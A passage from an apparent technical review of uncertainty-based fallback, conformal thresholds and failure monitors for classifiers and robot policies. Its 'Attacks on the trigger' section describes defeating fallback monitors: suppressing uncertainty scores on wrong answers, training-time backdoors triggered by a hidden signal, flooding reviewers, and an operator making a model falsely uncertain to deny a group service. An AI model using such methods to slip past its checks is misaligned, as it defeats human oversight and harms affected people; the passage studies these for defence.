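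The old rule's measured error on the quiz questions was within a quarter of a percentage point of the target for all four models, so its fault may matter little when there are many calibration cases. But *Learn then Test* is a better choice than the new rule for an engineer who needs a proof, because it answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons and its guarantee applies to the particular threshold in use.

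#### Who and what an average leaves out

Even when a bound on selective risk is correct, the error rate in a small group can be far above it. Suppose a system accepts scans from 1,000 patients, 950 taken on a common type of scanner and 50 on a rare one. If it is wrong on 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, its overall risk is 1.95%, which is within a 2% limit.

Engineers can set a separate threshold for each group if each has enough calibration cases. If the rare scanner produces 5% of accepted cases, the system must accept about 6,000 cases to collect 300 from that scanner. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops bounds for each group for models that abstain. Angelopoulos studies a related problem, removing bias from predictions of reoffending, and proves a guarantee that holds simultaneously for overlapping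 groups defined by race and sex. This guarantee is also weaker for smaller groups, because the bias it allows in a group is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population.

Another kind of average guarantee can fail for the accepted cases as a whole. A classifier with a conformal threshold can output the set of all classes it cannot rule out, and fall back if the set contains more than one. At a level of 10%, the sets contain the right class for at least 90% of inputs on average. For example, 900 of 1,000 sets might contain the right class, where 600 of the sets have a single class and 400 have several. If all 400 larger sets contain the right class, only 500 of the 600 single answers are right, so the system is wrong on 17% of the inputs where it acts. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) therefore uses one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and a second to control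 the error on those inputs.

### What a weak score costs

These guarantees hold even when the trigger score is poor. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that risk control works regardless of how well the original model fits the data. However, a weak score leads to lower coverage or, if the threshold was set on successes, more missed failures.

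Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same kind of ImageNet classifier. When the system answered 60% of images, its error was 10% if it ranked images by top probability and more than 20% if it ranked them by Monte Carlo dropout. With the dropout score, it would have to answer far fewer images to meet a 10% limit. A random score gives the same selective risk at every threshold, so a model that is wrong on 6.5% of inputs could meet a 1% limit only by never answering.

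Their procedure may also end without reaching the target. It then reports the bound it achieved, which can be far above the target if the score ranks inputs badly. An engineer who checks only that the procedure finished could deploy a threshold that does not meet the target.

### Why exploration needs no such guarantee

In active learning, a badly chosen example usually wastes one label. The learner then retrains and ranks the remaining examples again, so a poor choice in one round need not affect the next. In the earlier 50-round handwritten-digit test, a round that taught the learner nothing would have wasted only 2% of the labels. A bound on how often the score picks a useless example would add little, since the learner's error rate already shows its progress. In deployment, however, a missed failure does harm before any later round can correct it. Exploration during learning can also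 cause lasting damage, as with the agents that ask a mentor before an irreversible action.

The labels from exploration are also unsuitable for setting a fallback threshold. The learner chose those examples because they were uncertain, so they are not exchangeable with ordinary inputs. Answers that people give during fallback have a similar problem. They cover only the cases that the system handed over, so they contain no information about errors on the cases it accepted, which determine the selective risk. To check a threshold after deployment, an operator has to get labels for a random sample of accepted cases, including many on which the system was confident and probably right. Those labels would be of little use for exploration, but supporting a risk of 1% takes 300 of them without an error.

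## Thresholds under distribution shift and attack

Checking a random sample of accepted cases can reveal that a threshold has stopped working, but only after the errors have happened. The calibration guarantees give no earlier warning, because they hold only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, point out that changed surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors can make a robot's real error rate differ from the calibrated one. A system most needs its fallback in such conditions, because the model has learned least about them and is more likely to be wrong, but its uncertainty score is also less likely to reflect this.

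### Confidence far from the data

Consider a model that tells cats from dogs by weight alone, having learned from animals of up to 60 kg. It computes

*z* = 0.5 × (weight in kg − 8), and probability of dog = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The probability of dog is 0.5 at 8 kg, 0.73 at 10 kg and 0.998 at 20 kg. For a 500 kg horse, *z* is 246 and the probability is indistinguishable from 1, because the formula measures how far an animal is from the boundary between the two classes, and the horse is further from it than any dog.

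An ensemble does not help if its members share this fault. Here are three members with slightly different slopes and boundaries:

| Member | Formula for *z* | Probability of dog at 10 kg | Probability of dog at 500 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × (weight − 9) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 × (weight − 8) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.6 × (weight − 7) | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The ensemble members agree completely about the horse, although they disagree about a familiar weight. Total and epistemic uncertainty are both almost zero for the horse, so neither would trigger a fallback.

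Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the raw outputs linear within each of many regions of the input space. An input that moves far enough in one direction ends up in a single region, where the differences between the raw outputs usually keep growing and push the network's confidence towards 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks almost always become highly confident far from their data. However, pixel values have limits, so a photograph cannot be arbitrarily far away, and the theorem does not establish how often this will happen with real images.

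One remedy is to treat the weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a bell-shaped distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep a two-class network's confidence below a limit. Suppose the slope in the pet example has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and let *d* be the animal's weight minus 8 kg. Their approximation gives

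*z* = 0.5*d* / √(1 + (π/8) × 0.25² × *d*²).

For large *d*, the top and bottom grow at the same rate, so the probability levels off at 0.96. A 20 kg dog gets 0.94, so the horse still ranks as more certain than the dog, and than every other animal in the training range. Any threshold that triggered fallback for the horse would trigger it for all of them. Networks with many features can do better, because their weights are usually least certain in directions that the training data did not cover. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) later made the variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square, which brings the probability back towards one half.

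How much an ensemble's members disagree in practice depends on the kind of network. Gillis and Trappenberg rated ensembles highly, but their rating fits image classifiers better than graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road networks by combining each point's features with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that separately trained graph networks made very similar predictions. In classification, ensembles of five raised the probability given to the right answers by less than 1%, compared with about 20% on standard image benchmarks. The benefit was no larger under distribution shift. On one road network, the ensemble's log loss for traffic speeds was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from making the same prediction for every input.

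Larger ensemble members can also reduce disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes tests in which each member was the average of a smaller ensemble. As these smaller ensembles grew, their averages converged, and the disagreement between them separated images of house numbers from familiar CIFAR-10 images less well.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A novelty detector would flag the horse, but detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from predicting errors. The table compares a confidence threshold of 0.95 with a novelty detector that flags any animal over 60 kg.

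| Animal | Model's answer | Confidence threshold | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg cat | Dog, 0.73 (wrong) | Falls back | Acts |
| 90 kg mastiff | Dog, 1.00 (right) | Acts | Falls back |
| 500 kg horse | Dog, 1.00 (wrong) | Acts | Falls back |

The novelty detector misses the model's error on the cat because the cat is a familiar input. It also raises a false alarm on the mastiff, an unfamiliar input that the model gets right, although an operator who had never tested the model on very heavy dogs might accept that false alarm.

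Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how well confidence scores, such as the top probability, detect unfamiliar images. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar images that showed several objects received low confidence scores because more than one label fitted them.

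Scores based on distances between a network's internal features can also fail when the network has not learned features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. One network was trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, so it did not have to separate cats from dogs. A distance score distinguished dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A fallback may be working properly even when its detection rate is low. Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and was 96.3% accurate on familiar examples. When they used its confidence scores to detect examples from a different dataset, SNLI, over 95% went undetected. But SNLI poses the same task, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly, and falling back on the correct ones would have been a false alarm.

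More training data can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar examples accumulate. Li and colleagues found that a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting other images as its training set grew. Mutual information worked well for detection in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, but it may not work as well for models trained on much more data.

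A change in training can also make a network better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at predicting its own errors on familiar ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared a normally trained network with one trained using CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. CutMix made a classifier of ordinary photographs better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but made its confidence a worse guide to errors on familiar photographs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs also did relatively poorly at predicting errors.

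### Using two scores

A system can use both scores and fall back if either crosses its threshold. In the pet example, this would correctly trigger fallback for the cat and the horse, but it would also cause a false alarm on the mastiff.

Li, Sha and colleagues tested such pairs on a classifier of CIFAR-100 photographs. When they mixed in very different images, adding the best novelty score reduced the average selective risk from 0.368 to 0.313. With more similar images, the largest reduction was only from 0.203 to 0.196. These figures use the best thresholds for the test data at each level of coverage, so adding a second score could not have increased the risk.

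In a more realistic test, thresholds chosen under one shift were applied to another. They were chosen on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested with handwritten digits in place of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The F1 score here combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

| Thresholds | Confidence only | Novelty only | Both |
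|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on CIFAR-10 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Best possible for the digits | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still helped, but the borrowed thresholds lost most of the available gain. They required a top probability of at least 0.927, while the best pair for the digits required only 0.371. The system therefore probably rejected many photographs that it had classified correctly.

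Engineers can also train a model to be uncertain on unfamiliar images. In Li, Lu and colleagues' tests, this improved the detection of most other new kinds of image, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the model could otherwise have handled. It is a poor choice for a system that will encounter many variations of familiar things and few new kinds of things.

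### Reweighting the calibration set

When the mix of inputs changes in a known way, engineers can weight each calibration case by how common its type is in deployment divided by how common it is in the calibration set. Suppose a driverless car's classifier accepts 1,000 calibration images at some threshold. Of these, 900 are daytime images with 9 errors and 100 are night images with 10 errors, so the overall error rate is 1.9%. If half of the accepted images in deployment are from night drives, each daytime image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimated error rate rises to 5.5%, and the engineer can see that the threshold is too loose.

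Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this method requires the engineer to know the ratio or estimate it very accurately, and the relation between inputs and right answers to stay the same. Weighting cannot make a calibration set represent snow if the set contains none. Large weights also make the estimate less precise. Here, the 1,000 weighted images carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size.

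### A threshold that adapts

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method for changes that nobody can describe in advance. It adjusts the size of the conformal sets described earlier, which trigger a fallback if they contain more than one answer. A level *α*ₜ controls the size of the set at step *t*, with lower levels giving larger sets and so more fallbacks. After each step, the method updates the level:

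*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ).

Here *α* is the target share of sets that miss the right answer, errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and *γ* controls the speed of adaptation. With a target of 0.1 and a *γ* of 0.05, five steps might go as follows:

| Step | Level | Right answer in the set? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | No | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | Yes | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | Yes | 0.065 |
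| 4 | 0.065 | No | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | No | −0.025 |

Each miss lowers the level by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. When the level is below zero, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises. Because the level cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1, the long-run share of misses must approach one in ten for any sequence of data.

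After *T* steps, the share of misses is within (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*)/(*γT*) of the target. Gibbs and Candès used a *γ* of 0.005, which gives a margin of 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger *γ* tightens the bound but makes the level vary more.

In tests on daily stock-market volatility, a fixed level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept the share of misses near the target. But the guarantee covers only the average over time. With a 10% target, a method that included every answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would also satisfy it. The adaptive method also does not prevent the first errors after a sudden change, because it reacts only to misses. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to shorten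 the delay in adapting, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the original update to safety checks that use a learned model of the world.

The update also needs the correct answer after every step. A stock's volatility becomes public the next day, but the correct answer may never be available for a case the system accepts.

### What deferred cases leave out

Suppose a system accepts 9,000 of 10,000 cases and defers the other 1,000, and the operator has labels only for the deferred cases. The model is wrong on 180 of the accepted cases and would have been wrong on 300 of the deferred ones, so its true error rate across all cases is 4.8%. An engineer who recalibrated on the deferred cases alone would estimate 30%. If a shift then doubled the errors on accepted cases to 360, the deferred cases would look the same and the estimate would still be 30%.

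Without assumptions about the 9,000 unlabelled cases, the engineer can conclude only that the model's overall error rate is between 3% and 93%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) makes the same point about the risk of the worst outcomes, and ranks missing labels by how much each would narrow the range relative to the cost of obtaining that label.

Random audits quickly reduce the uncertainty about how many accepted cases are wrong. If the operator labels a random 1% of the accepted cases, each of those 90 labels stands for 100 cases and should get a weight of 100. Two errors among them would give an estimate of 200 errors, close to the true 180. If the operator instead pooled all the labels without weights, the 302 errors among 1,090 labels would give an error rate of 28%. The weighted estimate is still rough, because an audit of this size has a 16% chance of finding no errors.

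*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this weighting in a system that checks the quality of posts. A model scores the posts that simpler filters could not settle. Posts with low scores pass automatically, and the rest go to reviewers. Pinterest labels the automatically passed posts mainly through audits and records each post's probability of being audited. The share of posts passed automatically rose from 20% with the previous model to 42%, while the estimated share of bad posts missed fell slightly.

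Gao and colleagues warn that retraining on whatever labels arrive can amplify a model's blind spots. In an offline test on six months of data, they retrained the model monthly on a mixture of representative, uncertain and recent posts, and rejected any batch that differed too much from normal traffic. When the system passed half of the posts automatically, the model missed 13.3% of bad posts, compared with 17.7% when it was retrained on representative posts alone. Uncertain posts therefore helped the model learn, but the mixture also needed representative posts to stay close to the traffic the model would handle in use.

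The audit rate can also vary over time. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) tests a method that reserves some labels for regular checks and requests a short burst of extra ones after surprising results. With 100 labels, the method recovered within ten batches 64% to 80% of the time across three recurring changes. Gangrade and colleagues have the system abstain at random, which works like an audit before the system acts. If it does so on a share *p* of cases, it will usually discover a faulty classifier after a number of mistakes proportional to 1/*p*. At a rate of 1%, the average is 100 mistakes.

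### Attacks on the trigger

An adversary can do more damage than a natural shift because they can choose inputs for their effect on the fallback trigger. If they lower the uncertainty score below the threshold on an input that the model gets wrong, the error passes without a fallback. Someone who tampers with the model during training can make it confidently wrong whenever a hidden signal is present. Calibration on ordinary cases would not reveal this because those cases don't contain the signal.

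The opposite attack raises the score to force fallbacks. In the earlier example, 50 extra doubtful cases would take up half of the clinic's capacity of 100 reviews a day. A stricter threshold protects against attacks that lower the score but makes this one easier. An adaptive threshold can also be vulnerable. In the five steps above, three misses were enough to make the system fall back on everything for a while, and the method's guarantee would still hold.

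*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to inputs can make a deferral system send cases to the wrong expert or overload one of them. An attacker might profit by directing cases to an associate who charges for each one. The paper's defence trains the deferral rule against the worst change within a chosen size. It performed well in tests on classification and regression, but its protection depends on the attacker's changes staying within that size.

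Reviewers and their software need protection too. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat them as a computer system that attackers might flood with requests, deceive or infiltrate. Attackers could also bribe or threaten the reviewers. The proposed protections include encrypted communication, monitoring for hostile traffic, simulated attacks and staff training. The analysis covers a generalised system, so it offers a checklist but no evidence of how well each protection works.

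#### Abstention as a way to refuse service

The operator can also misuse the trigger. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting its members. The lender makes its model uncertain about them, then sends them through a long review that many will abandon. The paper shows that a model owner can lower the model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its answers accurate, so an audit that checked only accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

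The defence is to check calibration. If the model gives members of the group a top probability of 60% but is right about 95% of them, its error rate does not justify its low confidence. An auditor runs the model on a reference set of cases with known answers and looks for such gaps. A zero-knowledge proof stops the lender from substituting a different model or inventing scores. This cryptographic method lets the lender prove that the scores came from its deployed model without revealing the model.

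The audit works only if the reference set includes enough people from the affected group. Averaging over all applicants could also hide the problem, since a gap of 0.35 for 2% of them adds at most 0.007 to the expected calibration error. Even a large gap does not prove bad intent, because Hekler and colleagues found that some image classifiers are underconfident without having been manipulated. The effect on applicants is the same either way, and correcting the gap would remove it.

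### Exploration and unfamiliar inputs

Exploration is meant to find unfamiliar inputs. The pet classifier could request a label for a horse, add a third class, and classify the next horse correctly. When a deployed system receives its first horse, it has to use its existing uncertainty score to decide whether to fall back.

However, exploration does not always correct such a mistake. A learner that requests labels for its most uncertain inputs would never request one for the horse, because it classifies the horse as a dog with high confidence. When a model underestimates its uncertainty, exploration and fallback miss the same errors, so both need some randomly chosen cases to find them. A novelty score would detect the horse sooner.

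## Fallback in robots and other systems that act over time

The pet classifier makes one decision about each animal, but a robot clearing a table makes hundreds, and a monitor that checks each decision could raise a false alarm at any of them. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Successive steps are rarely independent, because a robot that is uncertain now will probably still be uncertain a moment later. False alarms therefore cluster, and fewer runs contain one than if the steps were independent. In the extreme case, where a run triggers an alarm at every step or at none, the share of runs with a false alarm equals the per-step rate of 1%. An engineer who knows only the per-step rate can't tell how many runs the monitor will interrupt.

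Setting a stricter false-alarm limit at each step requires many successful runs. If a run has 100 independent steps, keeping false alarms to 5% of runs means allowing a rate of about 0.05% per step, and the split conformal rule requires nearly 2,000 successful runs to support a limit that low. Applying the same rule to whole runs requires only 19 successful runs for a 5% limit.

### One threshold for a whole run

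Engineers apply the rule to whole runs by reducing each successful run to a single number. The simplest choice is the run's largest score, because a run triggers no alarm if its largest score is below the threshold. Using one number per run allows the steps within a run to be correlated, as long as the runs are exchangeable. Another choice is the largest amount by which the run's score exceeds the usual score for that time step, which gives a threshold that varies over time.

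Suppose a robot moves a cup in four stages. Some earlier successful runs supply the average score at each stage, and four further successful runs supply the calibration data:

| | Reach | Grasp | Carry | Place | Largest score | Largest rise above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier runs | 10 | 50 | 20 | 10 | | |
| Run 1 | 12 | 55 | 20 | 11 | 55 | 5 |
| Run 2 | 8 | 46 | 27 | 10 | 46 | 7 |
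| Run 3 | 11 | 60 | 18 | 13 | 60 | 10 |
| Run 4 | 15 | 49 | 22 | 9 | 49 | 5 |

With four runs and a 20% limit on false alarms, the rule picks the largest of the four numbers, so the constant threshold is 60. The band is the average at each stage plus 10, which gives 20, 60, 30 and 20 for the four stages.

Now the robot loses its grip while carrying the cup, and its scores are 11, 52, 45 and 48. The constant threshold misses this failure because all four scores are below 60, a score it has to allow for a successful grasp. The band triggers an alarm at the third stage, where the score of 45 exceeds the band's limit of 30.

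The band works less well when runs differ in pace. If the robot needs a second attempt at the grasp but then succeeds, its scores might be 10, 50, 50 and 20, and the band raises a false alarm at the third stage. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold because one of its tasks varies greatly in length.

Setting a separate 20% threshold at each stage gives 15, 60, 27 and 13 in this example. These thresholds are tighter than the band, but the false alarms accumulate again. Over four independent stages, up to 59% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm.

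### FIPER: unfamiliar scenes and scattered actions

Many robots learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations, by imitating human demonstrations. At each decision, a generative policy draws a short sequence of future actions at random from a learned distribution of plausible sequences. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, a monitor for such policies that needs no examples of failure.

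The monitor's first score measures how unfamiliar the scene is. It applies random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues designed for exploration, to the policy's internal features instead of the raw images. The second score measures how scattered the policy's proposed actions are. The monitor draws many action sequences for the same scene, divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells, and calculates the entropy of the positions at each future step.

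Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because demonstrators often solve a task in several good ways. Suppose four of eight proposals pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and four pass 10 cm to the right. Their standard deviation is 10 cm, but they fill only two cells, so their entropy is 1 bit. Eight proposals spread evenly across the same range have a lower standard deviation, about 6.5 cm, but a higher entropy of 3 bits if each is in its own cell. A system using variance would therefore treat a clear choice between two routes as more uncertain than the even spread.

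FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. A policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can scatter briefly during a successful run, so either signal alone causes many false alarms. Requiring both also preserves the guarantee, because if each sum exceeds its threshold in at most 5% of successful runs, both do so in at most 5%.

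Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, changing the objects or their positions to provoke failures. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that passes before the alarm, averaged over the failures caught.

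| Task | Test runs | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 66% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 73% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 71% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 20 | 85% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 96% | 27% |
| Average | | 78% | 30% |

The most accurate earlier method averaged 69% accuracy, with a detection time of 35%. FIPER's best results were on the tasks with only 20 test runs, and an earlier method was slightly more accurate on both block tasks.

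The averages also depend on the threshold. Römer and colleagues compared three types, and tried an alarm from either score as well as from both:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Largest score per run | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Both scores | Band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
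| Either score | Largest score per run | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either score | Band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Either score | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

FIPER's headline figures, in the third row, use the shortcut that has no guarantee for whole runs. With this shortcut, FIPER interrupted 35% of the runs that would have succeeded. The band, which has such a guarantee, gave the same balanced accuracy but detected fewer failures and took 50% longer to detect them.

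Even with the guaranteed thresholds, false alarms occurred in 13% to 16% of successful runs, although the limits ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%. Many test runs took place in altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also calibrated the thresholds on the same runs they used to train the novelty score, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee.

Because FIPER requires both scores to be high, it does nothing when a policy confidently picks up the wrong object in an unfamiliar scene, where the action score is low. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, call the rule brittle. Their monitor tracks the positions of objects relative to each other, which helps it catch errors such as placing the wrong item. They did not test it against FIPER, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

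### Detectors for general-purpose robot policies

FIPER's policies each performed a single task. Newer vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. Several generate actions by flow matching, in which a network turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next change.

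Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure epistemic uncertainty by how much two such networks disagree about these velocities. They fine-tune one pretrained model twice, with the data in a different order each time, to get the two networks. If *s* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action, their score is the average of

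*s*/(1 − *s*) × (difference between the velocities)².

The weight is 1 when *s* is 0.5 and 9 when *s* is 0.9, so disagreement near the finished action counts most. For exact velocities, the corresponding integral provably equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' action distributions.

The score had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative and 61% for FIPER's entropy score used alone. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, which, together with the balanced accuracy, implies that it detected about 63% of failures. The second network added 89 milliseconds to each decision. With four networks, accuracy on the real tasks rose from 73% to 78%, but the delay rose to 251 milliseconds.

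Römer and colleagues also used the same score for exploration, to choose which tasks and starting positions a person should demonstrate next. After 150 demonstrations, the robot's average success rate on three real tasks was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative selection method.

Imitation learning is a partial exception to the rule that fallback should be based on total uncertainty. Much of the randomness in actions comes from demonstrations that do the task well in different ways, and this variation is harmless. It raises an entropy score but has little effect on disagreement between networks. However, disagreement would also fail to detect the risk in a familiar movement that both networks agree on but that fails by chance one time in five. To catch such failures, a robot needs an estimate of the probability that the task will fail, which uncertainty about the action does not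 provide.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, estimate failure more directly by training a small network on successful and failed runs, labeling only each run's outcome. Training pushes the network's highest score in a failed run above its highest score in a successful one. Within a failed run, it also pushes scores after the sharpest rise above those before it, so the network learns roughly when the run went wrong.

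The table compares the three detectors. The second and third papers report a time-weighted accuracy, in which a detected failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. The table's detection times for these two papers are estimates based on that accuracy. The estimate for Hide-and-Seek assumes that the detector was equally accurate on failures and successes.

| Detector | Trained on failures? | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
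|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | No | 78% | 30% |
| Velocity disagreement | No | 72% | About 38% |
| Hide-and-Seek, on new tasks | Yes | 83% | About 41% |

The tests used different robots and tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. On the tasks in the last row, FIPER's entropy score alone had a balanced accuracy of 60%, which suggests that examples of failure help considerably. The trained detector was also more accurate than a general vision-language model that watched the video, and it took 0.001 seconds per step, compared with 2.343 seconds for that model.

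Both the scores and the thresholds work less well on new tasks. On another benchmark, Park and colleagues found that balanced accuracy fell from 86% on familiar tasks to 71% on new ones. They calibrate the band on successful runs, and its guarantee assumes that those runs are exchangeable with later ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions.

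In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such limits hold. They used the method from *Learn then Test* to set one threshold intended to limit both false alarms and missed failures. Under familiar conditions, both limits held in every experiment where the method found a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of such experiments, compared with at most 21% for other detectors.

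Small calibration sets make false-alarm rates hard to control, even for a single task. Ward and colleagues had only seven successful runs with which to calibrate a two-armed robot that handles cables. They smoothed the scores and used the largest from each run, which avoids treating correlated steps as independent. But seven runs cannot support a false-alarm limit below 12.5%, and the actual rate did not always match their 15% limit.

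### An alarm that leaves time to act

A correct alarm can still be useless if it comes too late. If a monitor reports that the robot has already dropped a glass, no fallback can prevent the failure.

Some robot failures need a faster response than others. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, uses a fast detector for erratic movement and a slow one for lack of progress. The fast detector compares each new plan with the overlapping part of the previous plan and adds up the differences over the run. The slow one uses a vision-language model to assess the video. In 20 real attempts to push a chair, half of them failures, the fast detector caught 80% of failures after an average of 9.8 seconds, and the slow one caught 90% after 12.9 seconds. Together they caught all ten failures after an average of 9.6 seconds, with one false alarm. Agia argues that a stalled robot needs no urgent response, so the vision-language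 model's delay matters less for that kind of failure.

Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its detectors does, while FIPER requires both. Sentinel's rule catches more failures, but the limits on false alarms add up, so two detectors with 5% limits guarantee only that the combined false alarm rate is at most 10%.

Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes by the time a person would have stepped in. They trained their detector on the part of each failed run before that point, because the rest shows a run that has already failed rather than one that is about to. On new tasks, this raised their early-detection score by up to 30% over that of the best other trained detector.

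An alarm can come too late for recovery even if it comes before the visible failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at regular points, then restarted the simulation from each point many times with different responses. They called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate gave the response at least a 50% chance of success in the time left.

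One policy failed 66 times on a set of altered tasks. Only 14 of those failures had a saved point from which simply continuing would probably have worked. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, released its grip if necessary and backed away, raised the number to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would have had no promising response to trigger. The estimate may miss some recoverable points because it began with only four restarts at each.

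A robot in a simulator can also abandon the attempt and start again. This always remains possible, but it wastes a run that would have succeeded. Suppose one run in eight fails, and stopping a failing run at once saves time worth 0.2 resets. A false alarm costs 1.2 resets, including the repeated work. There are seven successes for every failure, so even a perfect detector of failures breaks even when

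7 × false-alarm rate × 1.2 = 0.2,

which gives a rate of 2.4%. With measured run lengths and their own cost assumptions, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found break-even rates between 2.0% and 3.3%. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, added 0.08 resets to the cost of each completed task compared with never intervening.

By that standard, FIPER's 35% false-alarm rate would be far too high. But in these simulations a failure only wasted time, because every failed run continued until the time limit. If a failure could break the robot or injure someone, stopping it would prevent much more harm, and the break-even rate would be higher.

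### A shield that predicts failure

A shield checks an action before the robot carries it out. Kim and colleagues built one for the robot that tilts an opaque bottle, using the learned world model described earlier. The policy proposes 16 steps, and the world model predicts the chance of a spill at each. If all of these are below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight steps and the check repeats. Otherwise a fallback controller takes over with a plan designed in advance.

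They set the threshold from 50 runs that ended in a spill, aiming to let through at most 12% of such runs. The threshold was 0.24 for the world model with a camera and a touch sensor. It was only 0.02 for the model with a camera alone, because that model had given many real spills a very low probability. Each shield then faced 50 full bottles and 50 empty ones:

| Shield | Full bottles spilled | Empty bottles that triggered fallback |
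|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

With full bottles, calibration gave both shields the same safety rate, close to the target. But the weaker model raised twice as many false alarms, because it had to classify almost every tilt as dangerous to reach that rate.

### When stopping is the danger

Stopping in place is a natural fallback for a robot arm over a table, but not for one holding a pan on a hotplate. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, where the wax must not exceed 72°C. Without intervention, the robot's policy kept the pan still, so the fallback had to lift it.

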